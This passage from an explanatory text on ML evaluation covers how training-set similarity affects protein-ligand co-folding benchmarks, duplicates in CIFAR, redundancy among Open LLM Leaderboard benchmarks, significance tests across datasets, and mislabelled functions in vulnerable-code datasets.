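### Runs N' Poses: accuracy at each level of similarity

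CleanSplit classifies data as either similar or different. A benchmark can instead measure how similar each test item is to the training data and report accuracy at each level of similarity. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) did this for a newer kind of model, using Runs N' Poses, a benchmark the same team first released in 2025.

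These newer models, called co-folding models, predict the structure of a protein-ligand complex, which scoring functions need as input. They start from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula, and predict the protein's shape together with the ligand's pose (its position and orientation). The best known is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

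Developers usually test such models on structures published after the training data was collected. Runs N' Poses does this too, with 2,600 systems released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and the similar models Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. But laboratories keep publishing structures of the same proteins with similar ligands, so a structure released after the cutoff may still resemble one in the training data.

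For each test system, Škrinjar and colleagues looked for the closest system in the training data. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the pocket that the two systems have in common by the overlap between their ligands in shape and chemical features. If the systems share 90% of the pocket and the ligands overlap by 50%, the score is 45 out of 100. Three quarters of the test ligands scored above 50, as did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an earlier test on which these models had done well.

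A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its contacts with the protein were mostly right. For all four models, the success rate rose clearly with similarity to the training data.

To check whether unfamiliar systems are harder, the researchers ran a control with docking, an older method that uses physical rules to fit a ligand into a pocket. Given the protein's true shape, docking did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar systems are not especially hard in physical terms, at least for a method that already has the right pocket.

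They also checked whether a few popular proteins explained the trend. The benchmark includes 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme with different ligands, and 136 structures of protein kinases. The trend was the same when they kept only one system from each group of similar ones. It became more regular when they left out ligands that are very common in the archive, such as the helper molecules that many proteins use. Those common ligands had accounted for most of the successes at low similarity.

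As with binding affinity, copying from the training set worked well. Placing each ligand where the closest training system has its own ligand, then adjusting it to avoid collisions, did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 in the high-similarity groups. The method can't be used in practice, because finding the closest training system by this score requires knowing the true pose.

The difference also depends on what information the model receives, so the curve doesn't prove that similarity alone causes it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, on 50 complexes from well-covered protein families and 50 from rare ones. Boltz-2 got 66% of the first group right and 2% of the second. When the researchers also gave it the sequences of related proteins, as users of these models normally do, its score stayed at 66% on the first group and rose to 46% on the second.

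### Why the curve says more than the average

Polaris' public version of *Runs N' Poses* contains 2,073 systems, of which only 76 have a similarity below 20 and 477 have one above 80. If a model's success rate on those 76 rose from 25% to 50%, its overall average would increase by less than one percentage point.

The average can also rise when the model has not improved. Suppose a model gets 80% of familiar systems right and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 60% of the test systems are familiar, it scores 60% overall. If its developers then add training data that makes 80% of the test systems familiar, it scores 70%, even though its success rate on each kind is unchanged.

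Boltz-2's training data runs to June 2023 and includes more than 25,000 additional structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the larger training set moved more test systems into the high-similarity groups, but that Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1 at the same level of similarity.

The curve has few systems at the low-similarity end, which matters most. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared four models on 90 ligands with a similarity below 20. AlphaFold 3 got 28.9% right, ESMFold2 27.8%, Protenix 21.1% and OpenDDE 15.6%. With only 90 ligands, each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the order of the first three could easily be due to chance.

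### Models that do better on unfamiliar complexes

Some newer models do better on complexes that are less similar to the training data. In *Pearl*, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained partly on artificial complexes that they generated with physics-based methods. When the best of five predictions was counted, Pearl got 85.2% of Runs N' Poses right, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. It also generally led in the low-similarity groups. On 111 unpublished structures from the company's own projects, it got 62.0% right, compared with 36.6% for a version of Boltz-1. All these figures are higher than a user would get, because a user can't tell which of the five predictions is best. Dobles and colleagues say that Pearl still memorises. In one case, it put a ligand in a part of the pocket where training ligands sit, but the true position was elsewhere.

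The largest gain came from Isomorphic Labs (2026), which announced IsoDDE in February. On systems with a similarity below 20, IsoDDE got 50% right and AlphaFold 3 got 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few systems.

The meaning of the gain is less clear, because the company has not disclosed how IsoDDE works or exactly what data it was trained on. The similarity scores compare each test system with public structures, so if a model was also trained on private ones, a system that looks unfamiliar may closely resemble a structure in its training data. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals notes that the company had sought access to drug firms'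 private structures, and that nobody outside knows how much these contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that they were essential, because his own team is making gains with public data.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

Overlap doesn't always change which model looks best. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, for test pictures duplicated in the training data. For each of the 10,000 test pictures in each set, a neural network found the most similar training picture, and a person then checked the closest pairs. Most matches were the same photograph with small changes, such as a shift in colour or position. About 3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100 had duplicates.

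Barz and Denzler replaced these pictures with new ones from the collection that both sets came from, and tested six models. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, replaced | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
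| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |

Every model got worse, but their ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only DenseNet-BC and WRN-28-10, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places.

The duplicates account for only part of the increase. ResNet-110 had correctly classified all 286 CIFAR-10 test pictures that had a copy in the training set. Dropping them without replacement would raise its error from 5.26% to 5.41%, but replacing them with new pictures raised it to 5.77%. It must have got about one in six of the new pictures wrong, three times its usual rate. The new pictures were evidently harder than the old ones, and Recht and colleagues also found new pictures harder when they collected CIFAR-10 a second time. To measure the effect of duplicates alone, an evaluator should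 therefore also report the score with the duplicates left out. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) did this for several image test sets and found that the results barely changed.

The ranking stayed the same because the duplicates were a small part of the test and all six models had benefited from them to a similar degree. On CIFAR-10, the duplicates could shift the gap between two models by at most about 3 points. In CASF, by contrast, about half of the test complexes had close relatives in the training set, and Pafnucy benefited from them far more than GEMS did. Barz and Denzler add that all their models were large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller model that recognised new pictures just as well would have scored lower on the original test, and its developers might never have published it.

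### How much overlap a test should have

A good test can have some overlap with the training set, because chemists often start from a molecule that is known to bind and try many small variations on it. Škrinjar and colleagues call accuracy on such series an important goal. A test that removed every familiar protein would provide little evidence of a model's accuracy on them.

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested models on one coronavirus enzyme and hundreds of new ligands. AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the ligands in the right area of the pocket, compared with 83% for a docking program. The study also reports accurate poses for ligands unlike those in the training data. This is good evidence for chemists who work on that enzyme, but it can't show how the models would do on other proteins.

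The right amount of overlap depends on the claim being tested. The earlier model, which gets 80% of familiar systems right and 30% of unfamiliar ones, would be right 77.5% of the time in a project where 95% of the cases are familiar, and 35% of the time in one where 10% are. Readers can work out the figure for their own mix of cases if they have results at each level of similarity, but not if they have only an average over the benchmark's mix. *On Improving Experimental Binding Affinity Predictions with Synthetic Data* (Ryczko, Zin and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and provides two test splits, one with cases unlike the training data.

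CleanSplit may still be too easy as a test of performance on entirely new proteins, because it keeps training complexes that have the same protein as a test complex if the ligand is different enough. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a follow-up that Graber co-wrote, concludes that the common benchmarks do not reflect how hard new protein targets are. Researchers can build a stricter test from *GEMS* (2025), a public dataset with the similarity of every pair of complexes in PDBbind.

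Exact copies of training complexes are harder to justify in a test set than close relatives, because nobody needs a model to predict an affinity that is already in a database. Similarly, a coding test is weak evidence of a language model's ability if the model has trained on the solutions. For close relatives, a fair test is whether the model beats a look-up that uses the same relatives. Pafnucy easily did so on the original CASF, so it could be useful for familiar complexes, even though its score was weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

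High similarity to the training data doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a small chemical change can make a ligand bind in a different pose, and that the models would probably still predict the pose from the training data, with high confidence. Users also can't place a new case on the curve, because calculating its similarity score requires the true pose.

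Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*. They analysed existing predictions by seven models for complexes in Runs N' Poses, measuring how well each model's 25 predicted poses agreed for each complex it covered. Agreement separated right predictions from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for a confidence score that the models produce themselves. It also did better than similarity to the training data. However, a model can give the same wrong pose 25 times, so agreement does not prove that a prediction is right.

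## The Open LLM Leaderboard: six scores that mostly agree

A test set can resemble the training set, as in drug binding, or another test set. The COVID-19 datasets resembled each other because they shared images or sources, but scores on two benchmarks can agree closely even when the benchmarks share no questions. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the rest, a developer who reports wins on several gives little more evidence than the first win provided.

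The Open LLM Leaderboard is useful for measuring such agreement because it scored thousands of language models in the same way. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published the second version in 2024 and ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a word limit. BBH has 24 reasoning tasks, and MuSR has reasoning puzzles set in long stories. MATH has competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 models to find out how many separate things the six benchmarks measure.

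### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao start from a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and subtract each benchmark's average from its row. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then splits the table into separate patterns of difference between models. In one pattern, for example, some models may be better than others at everything, while in another, models that are better at mathematics are worse at following instructions. Each pattern has a singular value σ, and σ² is proportional to how much of the variation in scores it accounts for. The effective dimensionality is

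ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

If one pattern accounts for all the variation, ED is 1. If k patterns account for equal shares, ED is k.

If two benchmarks have the same spread of scores and a correlation of 0.96, the two patterns are the sum and the difference of the scores, with σ² values in the ratio 1 + 0.96 to 1 − 0.96. So ED = (1.96 + 0.04)² / (1.96² + 0.04²) = 4/3.843 = 1.04. Adding the second benchmark raises ED from 1 to 1.04, whereas an uncorrelated benchmark would raise it to 2.

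For k benchmarks with equal spread, the formula simplifies to k/(1 + (k − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between pairs. The design effect, which gives the effective sample size for clustered questions, uses r instead of r², so ED is larger than the effective sample size. If six benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.72, ED is 1.67, but their average is only as precise as the average of 1.3 independent results.

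The six leaderboard scores have an ED of 1.66. BBH and MMLU-Pro are nearly interchangeable, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and leaving out MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02. IFEval is the most distinct of the six. Its correlation with MuSR is only 0.32, and leaving it out changes ED by 0.30, more than leaving out any other benchmark.

The names of a benchmark's parts don't reliably show how much the parts differ. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro range from biology to economics, yet together they have an ED of 1.1, and the model rankings for mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. Reporting that a model leads in all 14 subjects therefore adds little to reporting that it leads on MMLU-Pro overall.

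Other researchers found similar agreement in other tables of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models to a single factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 85% for 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and finds that two numbers per model reproduce most of a newer table that includes frontier models. A possible exception appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which reports an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks but only 0.04 between the coding test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. That value is weak evidence, because it lies outside the range of 0.42 to 0.96 that the same paper gives for its correlations, and the paper's main analysis covers only 19 models.

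### Why the leader changes although the scores agree

Because the six scores mostly agree, their weights in the average have little effect on the ranking as a whole, but they can change which model comes first. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights, and the leader changed in 38% of them. In all, 23 different models reached the top. The leader changed in 12% of cases when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

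The correlations cover all 4,576 models, which range from very weak to strong, and any one of the six benchmarks is enough to distinguish a very weak model from a strong one. The best models have similar averages, so their order depends on small differences in what each is good at. Suppose model A scores 3 points more than model B on five benchmarks and 10 points less on MATH. With equal weights, A leads by (15 − 10)/6 = 0.8 points. B leads if MATH's weight rises from 17% to more than 23%. Similarly, models with close scores on ImageNet swapped places when they were tested on new pictures.

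Leaving out a redundant benchmark can also change the leader. Without MMLU-Pro, the original leader falls to fourth. Nine of the original top ten models stay in the top ten, but 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which they chose for their independence, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

### What the number depends on

Correlations between benchmarks depend on which models are in the table. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to that benchmark. If the variance of ability is nine times that of the specific part, two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the table includes only models of similar ability, so that the two variances are equal, the same benchmarks correlate at 0.5.

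Across seven subsets of the leaderboard, defined by features such as size and model family, ED ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. Sha and Zhao also sorted the models by average score and calculated ED for 500 models at a time. ED was 2.65 for the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. So the benchmarks agree less about the strongest models, which most users would consider, than about those in the upper middle.

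The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5 over all the models, but at −0.64 over 188 mostly well-known ones. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, and a subset with a different mix of sizes can hide this. But the correlation in the subset stays negative when size is held constant, so size doesn't fully explain the reversal. When two tests correlate at −0.64, any average that gives both a positive weight has a correlation of at most √((1 − 0.64)/2) ≈ 0.42 with at least one of them, so a combined score would be a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities.

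ED also depends on the form of the table. It can't exceed the number of rows, so a table of six scores can't show more than six patterns, however varied the questions are. Splitting the six benchmarks into 43 subtasks gives an ED of 4.5, though only for the 188 models. For tables of right and wrong answers, ED is too high, because the randomness in single answers looks like additional patterns. In simulated tables of this kind, ED was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of abilities. The coding benchmark BigCodeBench has an ED of 29, but only eight of its patterns are stronger than those in randomly shuffled data, and only two or three reappear reliably when the models are split in half.

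Sha and Zhao accordingly recommend using ED to spot redundancy, not to count skills. They are less careful when they conclude that only 28% of the reported scores (1.7 out of 6) carry independent information. That percentage would be different for another group of models, and patterns of correlation are not the same as abilities.

### Three causes of agreement

Benchmarks may agree because they share questions or sources. MMLU-Pro, for instance, took many of its questions from MMLU, along with some of the wrong answers. A model trained on those questions scores higher on both tests. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found near-copies within individual benchmarks in the leaderboard's earlier version.

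The scores may also agree because four of the six tests share a format. The leaderboard runs BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro as multiple-choice tests, while IFEval and MATH require a written answer. A model that is good at picking options scores higher on all four even if it has no more knowledge than other models. Its higher scores are then good evidence of how it will do on other multiple-choice tests, but much weaker evidence of how it will do in conversations with users.

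Scores can also agree because they reflect a real general ability. A model that reads and reasons better will do better at law, chemistry and puzzles. In that case, the agreement helps evaluators predict how the model will do on a new task, but they still learn little about its particular strengths.

A correlation between two scores cannot show which of these causes produced it. If each score is the sum of a common part and an independent part, and the common part has four times the variance, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. This is true whether the common part is general ability, skill at multiple choice or the share of leaked questions a model has memorised. Testing more models makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but does not reveal its cause. To find the cause, an evaluator has to search the benchmarks for shared questions, retest the models in a different format, or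 add scores from unrelated tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that analyses of such tables can assume that the wording of instructions and the required output format do not distort scores.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found evidence that format and origin affect how closely benchmarks agree. Rank correlations were high between nearly all benchmarks, but significantly higher between those of the same family or format, at around 0.8. The history part of MMLU agreed more closely with MMLU's chemistry part than with a history test from elsewhere. If knowledge of history were the main cause of agreement, the two history tests should have agreed more closely than the two parts of MMLU.

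To get around this effect, the same researchers measured overlap without comparing scores directly. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, which is low for familiar material. From billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, they picked a small set for each benchmark, choosing tokens on which the models' perplexity best predicted their scores. By this measure, two benchmarks overlap if models with high perplexity on one set also tend to have high perplexity on the other. The average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks for the same kind of skill and 0.105 between benchmarks for different kinds. Sharing a family or format no longer made a significant difference. Coding was the most separate skill.

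These low figures are weaker evidence than the finding about families. With billions of tokens and only 32 models, many tokens will match a benchmark's scores by chance, and these chance matches lower the correlation between two sets even if the benchmarks test the same skill. Wu and colleagues do report that their method predicts scores for models it was not fitted to. They do not know why benchmarks in the same family agree, but suggest fine-tuning, leaked questions and shared skills such as reading as possible reasons.

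*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, August 2026) estimated more directly how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks for physical AI, which covers models that must understand space and objects well enough to guide robots. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487. The researchers then estimated each model's general ability from nine benchmarks unrelated to physical AI and removed the part of each score that this ability predicted. The average correlation fell to 0.250, so about half of the agreement came from whatever the 12 benchmarks had in common with the other nine.

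That common part is probably mostly general ability, but it could include skill at a format that both groups use. The remaining 0.250 may reflect either a real understanding of space or the multiple-choice format that ten of the 12 benchmarks share. The other two, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, both ask the model to point to a place in an image, and their scores correlate at 0.86. Pointing is both their format and the skill they are meant to test, so the effects of format and skill can't be separated even in principle.

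Navasardyan and Davtyan also measured how redundancy affects a ranking. Besides the pointing tests, they found one other pair with a correlation above 0.8. When they replaced each pair with its average, so that it counted once instead of twice, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dropped eight places, and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, gained nine. The researchers do not present the new ranking as the correct one, since someone who needs a robot to point at things could reasonably give pointing more weight.

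### What six wins out of six can prove

Suppose two models are equally good and chance alone decides which scores higher on each benchmark. If the six results are independent, the chance that a particular model wins all six is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. If the six benchmarks amount to two independent tests, it is (1/2)², or 1 in 4. Six wins are therefore strong evidence that a model is better if the results are independent, but almost no evidence if the benchmarks amount to only two tests.

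Between these cases, the answer depends on how strongly the differences between the two models correlate across benchmarks. The table assumes that the differences are normally distributed and that every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation.

| Correlation between the differences | Chance of six wins out of six for equally good models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.25 | about 1 in 15 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 7 |
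| 0.72 | about 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the model wins all six benchmarks one time in seven. Differences with this correlation arise if each benchmark's result is its own random number minus a random number shared by all six, with all seven drawn independently from the same distribution. The model wins all six exactly when the shared number is the smallest of the seven, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

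An ED of 1.66 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.72, which would put the leaderboard in the fourth row of the table. But that correlation comes from all the models, and much of it may reflect real differences in general ability. Equally able models don't differ in this way, so if ability explains most of the agreement, a row with a lower correlation applies, perhaps the 0.25 that remained in the physical AI audit. If the agreement comes from shared questions or a shared format, equally able models can still differ in how well they handle those, and the chance of six wins stays near 1 in 4. An evaluator therefore needs to know why the benchmarks agree before using the correlation table to judge how strong the evidence from six wins is.

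The usual tests for comparing two models over several datasets come from a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Janez Demšar. He treated each dataset as a single observation, because a one-point gap can mean quite different things on different datasets. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes his main recommendation, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The evaluator ranks the datasets by the size of the gap between the two models' scores, ignoring which model won, then adds up the ranks of the datasets on which the new model lost. A small total favours the new model.

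If it wins five of six and its one loss is the smallest difference, the total is 1. Only two of the 64 possible patterns of wins and losses have a total of 1 or less, so the chance is 2/64, or 3%. If the loss is the largest difference, the total is 6. Fourteen of the 64 patterns have a total of 6 or less, so the chance is 22%. A simple count of wins would give 11% in both cases.

Dehghani and colleagues warn that the test has little power with few datasets. If two models are equally good, the chance that a model named beforehand wins on all five of five datasets is 1 in 32. If the evaluator did not say beforehand which model should win, the chance of a five-out-of-five result is 1 in 16, which does not reach the usual 5% level. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, so adding near-copies of a dataset on which the model has already won makes the result look more significant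 without new evidence.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) examines how to count the datasets on which one model is really better than another. Researchers often test each dataset separately and count those with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the model were no better. If the datasets are independent and there are no real differences, this method has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false claim with 100 datasets, and a 46% chance with 12.

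Their method for dependent datasets sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the u-th by N − u + 1. The count is the number of datasets before the first product that exceeds 0.05. The chance that this count is too high is at most 5%, however the datasets depend on each other. For independent datasets, they recommend Ronald Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together and can find more real differences. In one comparison of two grammar parsers on seven kinds of text, Fisher's method supported five wins, compared with two for the ordinary count.

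Fisher's method is risky when datasets are dependent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real differences, 66 of them in two correlated groups. Fisher's method led to a false claim in 23.4% of the runs, compared with 4.6% for the method meant for dependent datasets.

One of their real examples compares two programs that judge whether a product review is positive. The programs were trained on reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and tested on another, such as kitchen appliances. Four kinds of product give 12 combinations but only four test sets, each used three times. The new program had a p-value below 0.05 in ten of the 12 combinations. The sixth smallest p-value was 0.0038, and 7 × 0.0038 = 0.027, which is below 0.05. The seventh was 0.0119, and 6 × 0.0119 = 0.071, which is above 0.05. The evidence therefore supports a claim of only six wins.

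This method protects against shared test items but not against a shared format. Dror and colleagues treat two datasets as independent if they have no items in common and neither is a transformed version of the other. Most pairs of multiple-choice tests would meet that condition. The method can therefore establish that a model is better on six particular benchmarks, but not that it would be better on a seventh of a different kind.

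### Why fields rely on the same few datasets

Papers that all test on the same data can repeat one another's evidence, just as separate scores can. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how much papers rely on the same datasets, using 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks listed on the website Papers With Code. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient of dataset use, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task with five datasets has about this value if they account for 58%, 20%, 11%, 7% and 4% of uses.

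After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In language processing, the trend was weaker and its direction depended on the statistical model. The data end before most of today's language model benchmarks existed, so they can't show whether the concentration has continued. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for a different task. A few elite institutions had produced the dominant datasets.

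Researchers reuse known datasets because building a new one is slow and expensive, results on a common dataset are easy to compare, and they need good results on recognised benchmarks to get published. Dehghani and colleagues describe reviewers who object that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset", whether or not the dataset suits the method. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one had used GLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Seven of the eight require the model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favours designs that can compare the texts directly. Hundreds of papers whose GLUE results agree are therefore partly repeating one finding about this kind of task.

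### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Dehghani and colleagues call the result a benchmark lottery, because a method's success depends partly on which tasks its field happens to have adopted. To measure this, they ranked 55 models by their average score on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three.

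Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, is equally sensitive to the choice of tasks. Dropping one task sometimes changes the winner, and four different models come first across the five single tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking on a single task has an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation is negative. Two VTAB tasks, counting objects and judging distances, use the same pictures, so those pictures count twice in the average.

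Some of this disagreement is chance. Many of the 55 SuperGLUE models are variants of one design with similar scores, and their order could change if someone trained them again. In that case, a change of winner between subsets of tasks is not evidence that the tasks measure different abilities. The VTAB result is harder to explain by chance because its 32 models differ in design, size and training data. Its averages for natural photographs, for medical and satellite images, and for tasks about the layout of a scene each put a different model first.

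## Detecting vulnerable code: labels assigned by rule, not by reading

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over a machine. Many researchers have trained models to find such flaws in code. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on the subject and found that in 88% of them, the model's task is to decide whether a single function (a named block of code that does one job) is vulnerable.

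A neural network needs thousands of vulnerable functions to learn from, and experts take a long time to identify them. Two of the researchers behind that survey also spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions by hand, about half an hour each. At that rate, checking the 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul, a large dataset of C and C++ code, would take about 9,500 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Checking its 330,492 functions labelled safe would take far longer.

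Older test suites used deliberately written flaws, so their labels were correct from the start. But *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that artificial flaws are easier to detect than real ones and that the ranking of detectors reversed from one suite to another.

### How a repair becomes a label

Newer datasets draw on vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed. Developers save each set of edits to a project as a commit, and when a commit fixes a known flaw, they often link it to the flaw's entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A script can collect these commits and label every function they changed as vulnerable before the change and safe after it. Under the same rule, unchanged functions in those files also count as safe.

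Fan, Li and colleagues built BigVul (*A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, 2020) by starting from the CVE list and downloading the linked projects. Chen, Ding and colleagues built *DiverseVul* (2023) from 7,514 commits they took from websites where developers discuss security problems. For *Devign* (2019), Zhou, Siow and colleagues first searched commit messages for security keywords. Four security researchers then spent 600 hours deciding which of 48,687 commits fixed a vulnerability, an average of 44 seconds per commit. They judged whole commits, and each changed function took the label of its commit.

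An invented example shows where the rule goes wrong. The function `read_name` copies a user's name into a space for 64 characters without checking the name's length, so a longer name overwrites other data in memory. A developer fixes this and tidies some code in the same commit.

| Function | Change in the commit | Label under the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_name` | Adds a length check | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
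| `load_user` | Passes the size of the space to `read_name` | Vulnerable | Safe |
| `print_name` | Renames a variable | Vulnerable | Safe |
| `save_name` | Removes spaces at the ends of lines | Vulnerable | Safe |

Three of the four labels are wrong. The dataset now also has two copies of `save_name` that differ only in spacing, one labelled vulnerable and the other safe. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, looked for such contradictions in BigVul, DiverseVul and a third dataset, PrimeVul. Ignoring comments and spacing, they found 25,807 different functions labelled vulnerable, and 10.5% of these were also labelled safe.

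They also describe a real commit much like the invented one. It repaired a flaw in one function of the compression library zstd and added logging lines to three others. BigVul labels all four functions as vulnerable.

### What people found when they read the functions

Several teams have drawn random samples of functions labelled vulnerable and checked the labels by hand. The table shows the percentage of labels that each team judged correct. The teams include Croft and colleagues, in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), and Ding, Fu and colleagues, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). Ding, Fu and colleagues checked Devign and SVEN themselves and took the other figures in their column from Chen and colleagues.

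| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80 | 24 | 47 |
| BigVul | 54 | 25 | 39 |
| CrossVul | – | 48 | – |
| CVEfixes | – | 52 | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60 | 65 |
| SVEN (labelled by hand) | – | 94 | – |

The teams disagree mainly because they used different standards. Croft and colleagues accepted a "vulnerable" label if the function calls a vulnerable one, as `load_user` does, but the other two teams did not. Ding and colleagues also rejected the label if the flaw was spread over several functions. The samples were also small, and the 25% for BigVul appears to rest on only 32 functions, with a margin of error of 15 points. But even by the most lenient standard, nearly half of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong.

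SVEN is accurate but small, with only 803 vulnerable functions. Devign's low accuracy is more surprising, because people had reviewed its commits. Risse and colleagues traced 54% of the wrong Devign labels in their sample to commits that did not fix a vulnerability. The keyword search had picked up commits with messages such as "remove ad-hoc leak checking code". In DiverseVul, where the commits came from security reports, only 3% of the errors had this cause. Two thirds of the DiverseVul errors were functions like `load_user`, which developers had changed to fit a repair elsewhere.

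### F1 and the share of vulnerable functions

Most papers in this field report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are labelled vulnerable, and recall is the share of functions labelled vulnerable that the model flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers often multiply F1 by 100, and the scores below follow that convention. If only 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are right and all its "safe" labels are correct, a perfect detector has 100% precision but only 39% recall against these labels, so its F1 is 56. With the more lenient figure of 54%, its F1 is 70. Yet the best published F1 on BigVul is 96. A model can reach that score only by flagging many functions mislabeled as vulnerable.

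F1 also depends on how common vulnerable functions are in the test set, because the same detector raises more false alarms when more of the functions are safe. Suppose a detector flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 20% of safe ones. If 500 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, it raises 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones, and its F1 is 80. If 100 are vulnerable, it raises 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, and its F1 is 44. If 30 are vulnerable, its F1 is 19.

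Nearly half of the functions in Devign are labelled vulnerable, far more than in ordinary code. When Zhou and colleagues retested their model on data in which 10% of functions were labelled vulnerable, a share they took from a study of industrial code, its F1 score fell from 73 to 27.

Accuracy can overstate a detector's ability even more when vulnerable functions are rare. They make up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, so a program that labels every function safe is 97.3% accurate.

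### PrimeVul: stricter labels and a split by date

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging the commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul and relabelling the functions by two rules. The first labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one that the commit changed. The second does so if the flaw's description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function there. In manual checks of samples of 50, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were judged correct.

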